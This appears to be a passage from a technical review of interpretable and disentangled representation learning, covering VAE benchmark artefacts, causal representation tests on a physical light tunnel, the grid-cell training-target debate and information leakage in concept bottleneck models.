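If independent noise causes the alignment, a model whose noise can be correlated across dimensions should lose it, because its noise can rotate with the code. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a β-VAE on dSprites. It scored 0.12 on a variant of MIG, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. They had chosen β using the same score, which depends on factor labels, and this may have inflated the ordinary β-VAE's result. But they also measured how far each decoder's directions were from perpendicular, which requires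 no factor labels. On this scale, 0 means exactly perpendicular and a random decoder scores 1.86. The ordinary β-VAE scored 0.76 and the version with correlated noise scored 1.73.

The mechanism does not always determine the axes. For the white bar described earlier, J₁ and J₂ are perpendicular and equally long, so every rotation of the axes gives the same error. A VAE's noise favors particular axes only when the directions differ in how strongly they affect the pixels. Which axes it favors does not depend on which variables a program sampled before rendering the image, so the VAE recovers the factors only where they coincide with the local principal components.

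### Small changes that redirect the axes

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores depend on this coincidence. They altered the images of dSprites and Shapes3D slightly, so that the local principal components would favour a mixture of the factors. A network learned the alterations:

1. They trained several β-VAEs that differed only in their random seed, and used MIG to pick the most disentangled and the most entangled.
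2. They froze both encoders and kept feeding them the original images, so that neither code changed.
3. They trained a further network to output a faint pattern for each combination of factor values, which they added to the matching image. The training favoured patterns that made the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
4. They added the patterns to the whole data set and trained new models on it from scratch.

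An altered image is x + εm(z), where the pattern m(z) has entries between −1 and 1. The limit ε was 0.1 for dSprites and 0.175 for Shapes3D. Because the pattern depends only on the factors, the altered data set has the same factor values in the same combinations as the original. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues instead added random noise to the original images, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

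| Method | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

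On Shapes3D, the alterations lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder scored on the original images. Noise didn't lower the score of any VAE, so the loss came from how the changes were arranged, not just from disturbing the images. However, the noise matched the alterations only in maximum size. The mean square of the uniform noise is ε²/3, while that of a learned pattern could reach ε². This difference of at most threefold is unlikely to explain the β-VAE's drop, since the noise had no harmful effect at all.

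The results on dSprites are less clear. Noise also lowered the β-VAE's score, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the learned patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from one another, so noise can hide weaker factors such as orientation. The evidence for a specific effect therefore comes mainly from Shapes3D.

The last row of the table gives the results for permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a form of nonlinear ICA that has no decoder and adds no noise to its code. PCL trains a classifier to distinguish images in their true order in time from images in a shuffled order. It scored as well on the altered images as on the originals, so the altered images still contained the information about the factors, and at least one method could recover it.

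The order of images in time, which PCL uses and the β-VAE doesn't, probably isn't what protected PCL, because SlowVAE also learns from successive images and its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. SlowVAE's proof of identifiability assumes that most factors change little from one image to the next. The patterns didn't alter how the factors changed over time, so this assumption held as well as before. SlowVAE's original score therefore depended heavily on the same alignment that helped the other VAEs, and it was poor evidence that the method works for the reason given in the proof.

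Retuning the VAEs did not restore their performance. Zietlow and colleagues varied each method's main hyperparameter on Shapes3D and found some improvement only under much stronger regularisation, where models began to use fewer dimensions than there were factors. They discarded those runs because such models cannot recover every factor.

The patterns that PCL resisted came from a search for images that suit an entangled β-VAE, and nobody ran a similar search against PCL. The experiment establishes that VAEs depend on a property of the images that PCL does not depend on. PCL may well depend on some other property that a different search would expose.

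### Squares that are all equally far apart

Michlo, James and Klein (2022), in *Data Overlap*, removed a simpler convenience. Because of the noise in a VAE's code, the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. Such a mistake costs little if the two images are nearly the same pixel by pixel, so training tends to place similar images close together in the code. Michlo and colleagues call the cost of confusing two images their visual or perceived distance:

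$$d(x_a,x_b)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}(x_a,x_b),$$

where the reconstruction loss is usually the mean squared difference between pixels.

In the standard benchmarks, this distance between images often grows with the difference between their factor values. A shape that moves two pixels overlaps its old position more than one that moves six, so a VAE can put positions in order without position labels. The distances also suggest which factors a VAE learns first. On dSprites, the average distance between two images that differ in only one factor is 0.058 for vertical position, 0.056 for horizontal position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. Burgess and colleagues found that a VAE learns the factors in about this order as its capacity grows.

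Michlo and colleagues built a data set called XYSquares to remove the ordering. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each eight pixels wide and occupying one cell of an 8-by-8 grid. The horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares are six factors with eight values each, which gives 262,144 images. Moving one square switches off 64 of the image's 12,288 pixel values and switches on 64 others. The distance between the original image and the new one is therefore 0.0104 whether the square moves one cell or seven.

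The distance is also the same for a horizontal, vertical or diagonal move. All 64 positions of the red square are therefore equally far apart, and the loss does not favour splitting its position into a horizontal and a vertical factor. The loss does distinguish between the squares, since moving two of them produces twice the loss of moving one.

Michlo and colleagues trained the β-VAE and the method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues for image pairs, using eight penalty strengths and two code lengths. Even the best MIG and DCI disentanglement scores on XYSquares were far below those on the usual benchmarks, though they report the scores only as plots. The second method failed despite its weak supervision, but its guarantee assumes that factors vary continuously and that images change smoothly with them. XYSquares is far from meeting these assumptions because its squares jump eight pixels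 at a time.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Michlo and colleagues reduced the spacing between grid positions from eight pixels to one, while keeping the number of positions and images constant. Disentanglement improved as the squares in neighbouring positions overlapped more.

In the second, they went back to the original images and changed the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\hat x)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}(x,\hat x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}\big(\mathrm{blur}(x),\mathrm{blur}(\hat x)\big).$$

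The blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 63-by-63 window, so even squares on opposite sides of an image overlap once blurred, and they overlap more the closer they are. The weight α was 63², which offsets the faintness of the blurred squares. With this loss, both methods disentangled XYSquares much better. Since the images, the factors and the type of network were the same, the earlier failure came from a loss under which near and far positions were equally different, rather than from missing information or an incapable network.

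This recovery is good evidence about how VAEs work, but using it as evidence that they discover positions would be circular. Michlo and colleagues knew that the factors were positions and chose a blur that makes nearby positions similar. They warn that a loss suited to one factor may make another harder to learn, so someone who doesn't know the factors wouldn't know which loss to pick.

### A physical system with known factors

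XYSquares and the altered benchmarks are as artificial as the data sets they replace. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device to turn factors into images. They tested causal representation learning, which aims to recover factors that may influence one another and, in some versions, the graph of those influences. Researchers mostly evaluate such methods on synthetic data they generate to fit the method's assumptions.

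The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarising filters between the light and the camera dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between the filters. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. Gamella and colleagues set all five, so they knew the true factors behind every image and could draw them from whatever distribution a method required. They controlled everything except how the factors produced the measurements. A supervised network recovered all five factors from new images, which confirms that the images contain enough information to identify them.

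For comparison, they built a simulator that takes the same five inputs and produces synthetic images and sensor readings without noise. They ran one method from each of three families on both kinds of data, with five random starts. The table gives results for two of the three methods.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with true factors (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
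| Contrastive method: errors in the graph of influences (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: match between each factor and its own part of the code (1 is best) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: largest match with the wrong part of the code (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method learns from groups of images in which the experimenter has shifted one factor at a time. It did well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones, although the factors had the same distribution in both. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from the flickering light and the sensors, which violates the method's assumption that the same factors always produce exactly the same image. Their simulator generated images with a small neural network, so it may have differed from the tunnel in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test their explanation more directly.

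CITRIS learns from sequences and is given the factor that the experimenter changed at each step. It failed on both kinds of data, so real-world noise cannot be the main reason. In its earlier successes, the original researchers had used the true factors to select models during training. Gamella and colleagues left this step out because a user would not normally know the factors, but they did not test whether leaving it out caused the failure.

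The third method compares different kinds of measurement and tries to recover the factors they share. It recovered the three colours from camera images and light readings. It failed to recover either polariser angle from the images, even though they were paired with an almost exact reading of the angle. A supervised network of the same design could recover the angles from the images. The method again did about equally well on simulated and real data.

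Before these tests, Gamella and colleagues ran the methods on synthetic data like those in the original papers, searched widely over hyperparameters and consulted some of the original researchers. These checks make a simple programming error less likely, but for CITRIS and the third method they could not rule out an unsuitable architecture or too little data. A high score on synthetic data made for a method is evidently a poor guide to how that method will do on a simple physical system. Gamella and colleagues add that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, so failures there are more informative than successes.

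### Grid cells and the choice of training target

Researchers can also keep the task and change the format of the network's output. A dispute about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, concerns this choice of format. As an animal moves, each grid cell fires at many places that together form a regular triangular lattice. Several groups reported that similar units emerge in neural networks trained on path integration, the tracking of one's position from one's own velocity. If the lattice emerges without being imposed, path integration could explain why brains have grid cells.

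Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argue that grid-cell-like activity does not emerge unprompted. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated paths through a box 2.2 metres square. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities and had to output the current position. The form of this output varied between networks, even for the same position. Some had to output coordinates, and others the activity of a population of units that imitated the brain's place cells, each with its own preferred place. The target for each of these units was either a Gaussian bump around its preferred place or a bump surrounded by a trough.

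Most networks tracked position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one unit that resembled a grid cell. Grid cells appeared when the target was a particular bump with a trough, called a difference of softmaxes, but not when the targets were coordinates or plain bumps.

A theory from the other side of the dispute helps to explain the result. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, connected trained networks to older models in which regular patterns form spontaneously. Roughly, training amplifies whichever spatial frequency is strongest in the targets. For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the strength at frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to no pattern at all. A difference of softmaxes is approximately a narrow bump of width σ_E minus a wide bump of width σ_I with the same total,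 which gives

$$\tilde P(k)=e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

The two terms cancel at k = 0, so the peak is at a nonzero frequency and produces a repeating pattern. If σ_I is twice σ_E, the peak corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5σ_E, or 78 centimetres when σ_E is 12 centimetres.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target set the grid spacing in the trained networks, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas the brain has several groups of grid cells whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4. When they made the targets more like real place cells, with varied widths and several preferred places per unit, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grid cells disappeared.

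Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that all this agrees with their theory. In their view, hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it does not. Networks that violate a theory's stated conditions do not refute it, and if this theory rules out grids for plain Gaussian bumps, the absence of grids in that case counts in its favour.

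The theory covers more than the targets. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues also use it to explain why the lattices are hexagonal, which they attribute to a requirement that units never have negative activity. They also report that trained networks fit brain recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do, which a choice of target would not obviously guarantee.

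In a second paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) dispute how well the theory predicts what networks do. By their account, the reply had shown that grid cells survive changes in target width, but only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Using networks as large as those in the reply, they found that grid cells were still highly sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimetres. The reply had also offered new code in which plain Gaussian targets produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices were square and vanished with less dropout, the random silencing of units during training. The networks could still track position without dropout.

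They also tested targets that met the theory's condition on frequency without being a difference of softmaxes. In the 2022 experiments, one run out of 1,086 did as well as the difference of softmaxes, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds did not. Forbidding negative activity made units more hexagonal, as the theory predicts, but increased square patterns even more.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation for the fit to brain recordings. In an earlier comparison with recordings from mice, networks whose activity varied in more dimensions tended to score higher, perhaps because the regression could use those extra dimensions to predict the recordings. Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, though two other groups found a similar relationship for vision and hearing.

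Both sides agree that grid cells depend on the shape of the target, and much of their dispute is about how to describe this. It is therefore misleading to report that training on path integration produces grid cells without mentioning the target. According to the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that simple autoencoders can form grid-like units from the same targets without receiving any velocities, so grid-like units that form under these targets are weak evidence that path integration caused them. The theory may still be broadly right about how such targets produce lattices, but it would explain the brain's grid cells only if the brain learns from similar targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells have no surrounding trough. They also doubt that these models would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known of them.

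### Whether natural data share the convenient structure

A feature that makes a benchmark easy may also be common in real data. An object that moves slightly in a photograph usually overlaps its old position, so the ordering that XYSquares removes is not unique to dSprites. If the local principal components of natural images often coincided with the factors people care about, a VAE's reliance on them would be a useful inductive bias. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have this structure. Michlo and colleagues are more pessimistic, because noise and cluttered backgrounds can outweigh the differences that matter.

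Altered data sets cannot settle the question. Zietlow and colleagues searched for patterns that would mislead a β-VAE and found them within a small distance of the original images, but they did not estimate how often similar patterns occur in camera images. XYSquares is also a deliberately extreme case.

A physical system with adjustable inputs allows a more direct check. In the light tunnel, for example, one could change each input slightly, record how the image changes, and compare those changes with the local principal components of a large set of real images. The result would depend on how much each input typically varies, because an input that hardly varies contributes little to the principal components even if it strongly affects the pixels. Researchers would therefore have to take each input's range from ordinary use of the system rather than choose it for convenience.

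## Models whose dimensions are assigned to named concepts

A β-VAE gives size or position its own dimension only if the images and the loss happen to favour it. A designer can instead decide in advance what each dimension stands for and train it on labels, as in the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues. The model's factors are named concepts that people have labelled, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray.

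### From image to concepts to answer

The model's encoder g turns the image x into one score per concept, and its head f computes the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. The first was grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The second was identifying 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

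They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels from images, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The head receives the encoder's scores only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and then trains the head on the encoder's scores. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

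$$\sum_n\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)),y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_n),c_{nj}\big)\Big],$$

where y_n is the correct answer for image n, c_nj is its label for concept j, the two functions L measure errors, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. Only joint training lets errors in the answer change the encoder.

| Model | Arthritis grade error | Species error | Concept error, X-rays | Concept error, birds |
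|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The ordinary network had no concept loss, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the concepts from its internal activity.

The loss should produce high concept accuracy in the named layer, because the concept term is smallest when every score matches its label. A low error on new images shows that the training worked. The probe's results are better evidence of what a network learns without being trained on the concepts. For the X-rays, the linear probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck's predictions. The ordinary network had therefore learned a good deal about the concepts.

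The bottleneck also lets a radiologist who disagrees with a concept score overwrite it and see how the grade changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten scores with the true values, the grade error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

### How a score can carry more than its label

Concept labels are often yes or no, but the encoder usually outputs a soft score between 0 and 1. Suppose every patient in a data set has a bone spur, and half have mild arthritis and half severe. The label "spur" is the same for everyone, so a head that receives only the label can predict severity no better than chance. If the encoder outputs 0.6 for mild cases and 0.9 for severe ones, both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. But the scores also carry one bit of information about severity, so a head with a cut-off at 0.75 predicts it correctly for every patient.

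Joint training can favour this leakage. With the usual logarithmic loss, the concept loss averages 0.31 per image for the mixture of 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.11 if every score is 0.9. But the leak can also reduce the loss on the answer from 0.69 to nearly zero, so it lowers the total loss unless λ exceeds about 3.4. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds. Raising λ may not remove the leak, because scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would convey the same bit while adding only 0.005 to the concept loss, provided the head can distinguish them.

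Overwriting the scores exposes the problem. If a radiologist confirms every spur by setting its score to 1, the head classifies all the patients as severe, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an X-ray model trained jointly with a λ of only 0.01, where replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

### Experiments that look past the label

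Leakage can occur even when the encoder is not trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues sequentially trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They gave it only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the concept labels were always "no". A head given those labels would be right half the time, but a head given the encoder's soft scores was right 69 per cent of the time.

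Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it preserves some of the arrangement of the images. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, and that component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. That encoder had never seen a positive example, which is an extreme case, but soft scores reflect distance from a boundary in ordinary cases too.

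In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive. A jointly trained model had concepts for only two of them. When those two labels agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A head that receives the true labels can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two named scores predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three were independent in the data. Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn it.

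In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on the knee X-rays. They trained ten models, each with one concept, and compared each model with a head that received the true label for that concept. The table gives the average grade error over the ten and the error when a model had all ten concepts.

| Source of the concept values | One concept | All ten concepts |
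|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than is possible from that concept's true label alone, so its single score must have contained information about the grade that the label lacks. Sequential training also did slightly better than the true labels, which is consistent with the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found without joint training.

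Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels influenced each concept score for the birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. The researchers suspect that the methods for making such maps may be unsuited to this use. Another possible explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so an encoder could predict the wing pattern accurately by recognising the species from any part of the bird, with little use of the wing itself.

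### Measuring impurity and leakage

The standard disentanglement metrics are a poor fit for these models. MIG and DCI favour codes in which each dimension relates to one factor, but real concepts overlap. Birds with black wings also have dark wings, so an exact copy of the two labels would look entangled. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed an Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) that allows for this overlap. For each pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict label j from the learned score for concept i, and record its AUC as π_ij. They then do the same with the true label i in place of the score, which gives π*_ij. With k concepts, the score is

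$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}-\pi^*_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

It is 0 if the learned scores predict the labels exactly as well as the true labels predict one another. A companion measure, the Niche Impurity Score (NIS), tests whether each concept can be predicted from groups of dimensions that seem unrelated to it.

The metrics were tested on two codes for five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure code, "yes" became a random number between 0.95 and 1, and "no" a random number between 0 and 0.05. The impure code divided each of these ranges into 16 narrower ones, one for each combination of values of the other four concepts, so any one dimension reveals all five concepts.

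| Code | OIS (lower is better) | NIS (lower is better) | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 4.7% | 66.3% | 99.93% | 99.99% |
| Impure | 22.6% | 72.4% | 99.93% | 99.50% |

With exact mutual information, the impure code's MIG would be zero, because the top two dimensions carry equal information about each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the measured score to the way MIG estimates mutual information. For example, if an evaluator sorted the scores into 20 equal-width bins, all scores between 0.95 and 1 would fall into one bin and the hidden code would be lost.

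OIS also cannot detect how much a model relies on parts of the input away from the concept, because it compares scores with labels without accounting for which pixels produced the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a test that alters the input and reveals differences in this reliance between models that OIS and NIS both rate as free of impurities.

Those models differed in how much they relied on parts of the input away from the concept. OIS cannot detect this difference because it compares scores with labels, regardless of which pixels produced the scores.

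Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, criticise OIS on other grounds. It is well above zero even for models that pass only rounded, independently trained scores to the head, and it varies widely when one repeats the measurement on the same model. Their own measure of concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares the learned score ĉ_i with the true label c_i:

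$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

For the invented arthritis patients, the score has one bit of information about severity, the label has none, and H(y) is one bit, so CTL is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate these models. Two models of Shapes3D, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true labels and compared each model with a new head trained on those labels. The model with λ at 0.1 matched the new head, while the model with λ at 0.01 fell short by 67 percentage points. Across eight data sets, the correlation between this shortfall and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. *Concepts'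 Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) nevertheless uses OIS and NIS to judge concept quality.

### Remedies and a defence of leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concept labels contained no information about the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while rounding reduced it to about 50 per cent, the level expected from uninformative labels. Some extra information can still get through after rounding, since an encoder that missed spurs only in severe cases would convey severity through its mistakes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also notes that rounding lowers prediction performance.

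Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes besides a low λ. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage, but it levelled off above zero, and values of λ above about 10 could make the model worse at learning the task. They advise designers to start by training heads on the true concept labels. If even a flexible head does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. If no further labels are available, they would conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

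Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on OIS, now argues that this advice would rule out most real uses. Concept lists are rarely complete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls leakage benign if it supplies what the labels lack and leaves each concept in a known place where a user can edit it. One test used 22 of the bird concepts and added 500 unnamed units. Training included an extra term,

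$$L_Y\big(f(c,u(x)),y\big),$$

in which the true labels c replace the concept scores and u(x) stands for the unnamed units. This teaches the head to use the labels when somebody supplies them. The model identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the extra units, and correcting its concepts improved it further.

This is a good engineering result, but it does not show that predictions depend mainly on the named concepts. The gain of 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed information matters a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the five largest weights for each species were nearly the same as in the model without leakage, with an average overlap of 4.31 out of 5. But 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The response to corrections is also partly circular evidence, because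 the extra training term directly rewards that response.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's score with a vector. Correcting their concepts often improves task accuracy if training included some corrections, but the improvement can be unrelated to what the concepts mean. On two of five data sets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's correct value contained more information about the answer than the vector for its wrong value, so a correction can raise accuracy by selecting the more informative vector. They also cite a test on the bird data in which removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts hardly changed task accuracy.

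### Separate slices for driving skills

A designer can also assign a group of dimensions to each named concept. Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this for racing drivers in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*. Their method, SAIL, learns one code per driver from 1,545 simulator laps by 95 people. It divides the code into six slices for subskills such as vehicle handling and gaze control. To predict a lap, the model blends typical novice and expert laps in proportions that depend on the driver's code.

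Separate exercises provide a measure of each subskill, such as the sideways force a driver reaches in a handling drill. In some training steps, the model replaces one driver's handling slice with another's and generates a lap. A second network then predicts the other driver's handling measure from that lap. Schrum and colleagues call this counterfactual training because nobody drove the lap.

An ablation removes the swaps to test what they contribute. The table gives the racing results, with standard errors in brackets. The alignment ratio compares how well a slice predicts its intended measures with how well it predicts the others. The next two rows show how selectively changing one slice affects the behaviour that slice is meant to control.

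| Measure | With swaps | Without swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) |
| Targeted change index | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Relative influence ratio | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) |
| Error in predicted laps (lower is better) | 2.75 (0.12) | 2.75 (0.12) |

In the ablation, all three interpretability scores fell, both in racing and in a smaller study of baseball batting. In racing, only the drop in the alignment ratio is large compared with the standard errors. The ablation is good evidence that the counterfactual supervision produces the alignment between slices and measures. Prediction error did not change, so a code without that alignment predicts driving equally well, and learning to predict the laps does little to make the model divide skill into these six parts.

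It is less clear which part of the supervision matters. Schrum and colleagues say the reduced model was trained only to predict behaviour, which suggests that it was trained without the subskill measures as well as without the swaps. If so, the comparison cannot separate the effect of swapping from the effect of having labels. Testing a model trained with the measures but without the swaps would separate the two.

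The ablation also leaves open whether the slices correspond to real subskills, since the alignment ratio uses the measures that guided training. As an outside check, Schrum and colleagues compared the model's estimates with a professional coach's ratings of 22 drivers who were not in the training data, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Because both the estimates and the ratings concerned overall skill, this result supports the code as a whole. Supporting its division into slices would require a coach to rate gaze and handling separately.

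### Concept layers in language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. An automated system first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. Just before the model chooses a word, the layer splits its internal state h into a part k̂ built from the named concepts, a part û built from a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a residual ε. The score of a candidate word y is then a sum of three contributions,

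$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where W_y is a vector of weights for that word.

Madsen and colleagues stress that this division involves no approximation, which is true for any k̂ because they define the residual as h − k̂ − û. Outside training, the three parts therefore always add up to the original state, and the layer blocks none of it. If a word's score is 6, the named concepts might contribute 5 or 0, and the equation is exact in both cases. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call residual domination, and take several steps against it. These include randomly dropping parts of the residual during training and training the unnamed concepts to account for whatever the named ones miss.

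Their main empirical evidence comes from models trained with amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of about a thousand. Models trained with more computing power predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts and less on the residual. This counts against the worry that larger models would bypass the concept layer. However, a small residual is not enough to show that predictions pass through the named concepts, because the unnamed concepts can absorb what the residual loses. Showing that requires measuring the share of k̂ alone.

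Even a large share for k̂ could include leakage, because the named concepts have soft scores that the word-prediction loss can shape. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replace the scores with the true labels, always at the start of training and less often later. They also penalise correlation between the named and unnamed parts, but removing correlation does not remove all dependence. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts could still leak into one another in a model whose concept scores were uncorrelated.

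*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a stricter design for a narrower task, filling in a missing verb. A version of the language model Qwen computes concept values at several layers, combines them into a new vector, and uses that vector to score every word in the vocabulary. The original internal state does not feed directly into the output, so there is no residual to measure. The concept values can still encode information beyond the concepts they are named after.

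### When the names describe the working model

The names of a model's dimensions can be accurate even when its designers assigned them, as with a calculator whose designers decide which register holds which digit. The names describe how the model works if every prediction has to pass through the named scores and changing a score changes the output as its name implies. This doesn't show what a network would have learned without the labels, but someone who wants to check or correct this particular model may not need to know that.

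The defence requires that the input have no other route to the output. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct connection from image to answer prevents clean edits to a single concept, because the connection may also carry that concept. A model with a remainder can meet this requirement only in part, and it does so more fully the larger its named share.

The scores must also contain little information beyond the concepts they are named for, or the head must ignore the extra information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. One could calculate the exact effect of changing this variable and still be wrong about what had changed. CTL compares each score with its true label, which can detect extra information about the answer.

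Edits are a fair test only if the edited values resemble those the head received in training. In the bird models, the head received unbounded scores, so Koh and colleagues had to represent "yes" and "no" by unusually high and low values. Connecting the joint model's head to probabilities made edits work better, but raised the species error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. Edits are also weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for responding to them in the way being tested. Even when an edit changes the model's prediction, it does not show that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may help a model to predict arthritis even if it does not cause arthritis, so editing the swelling score can change the grade.

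Finally, the names have to remain accurate on the images the model is used on. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reshuffling the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. The bottleneck models' concept error was about 7 per cent, roughly double that on the original photographs. The names stayed fairly accurate, probably because many species share each attribute, so no attribute was tied to a single background.

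## What random baselines and planted features reveal

Koh and colleagues trained a linear probe to test what an ordinary network had learned about knee X-rays. A probe is a small model trained to predict a factor from another network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input, while that network stays fixed. The probe is trained with labels for the factor, so when it succeeds, the network may have encoded the factor, or the probe may have learned to compute it from activations that merely preserve the input. A null baseline helps to separate these explanations by repeating the measurement after removing or randomising the learning that the score is meant to detect.

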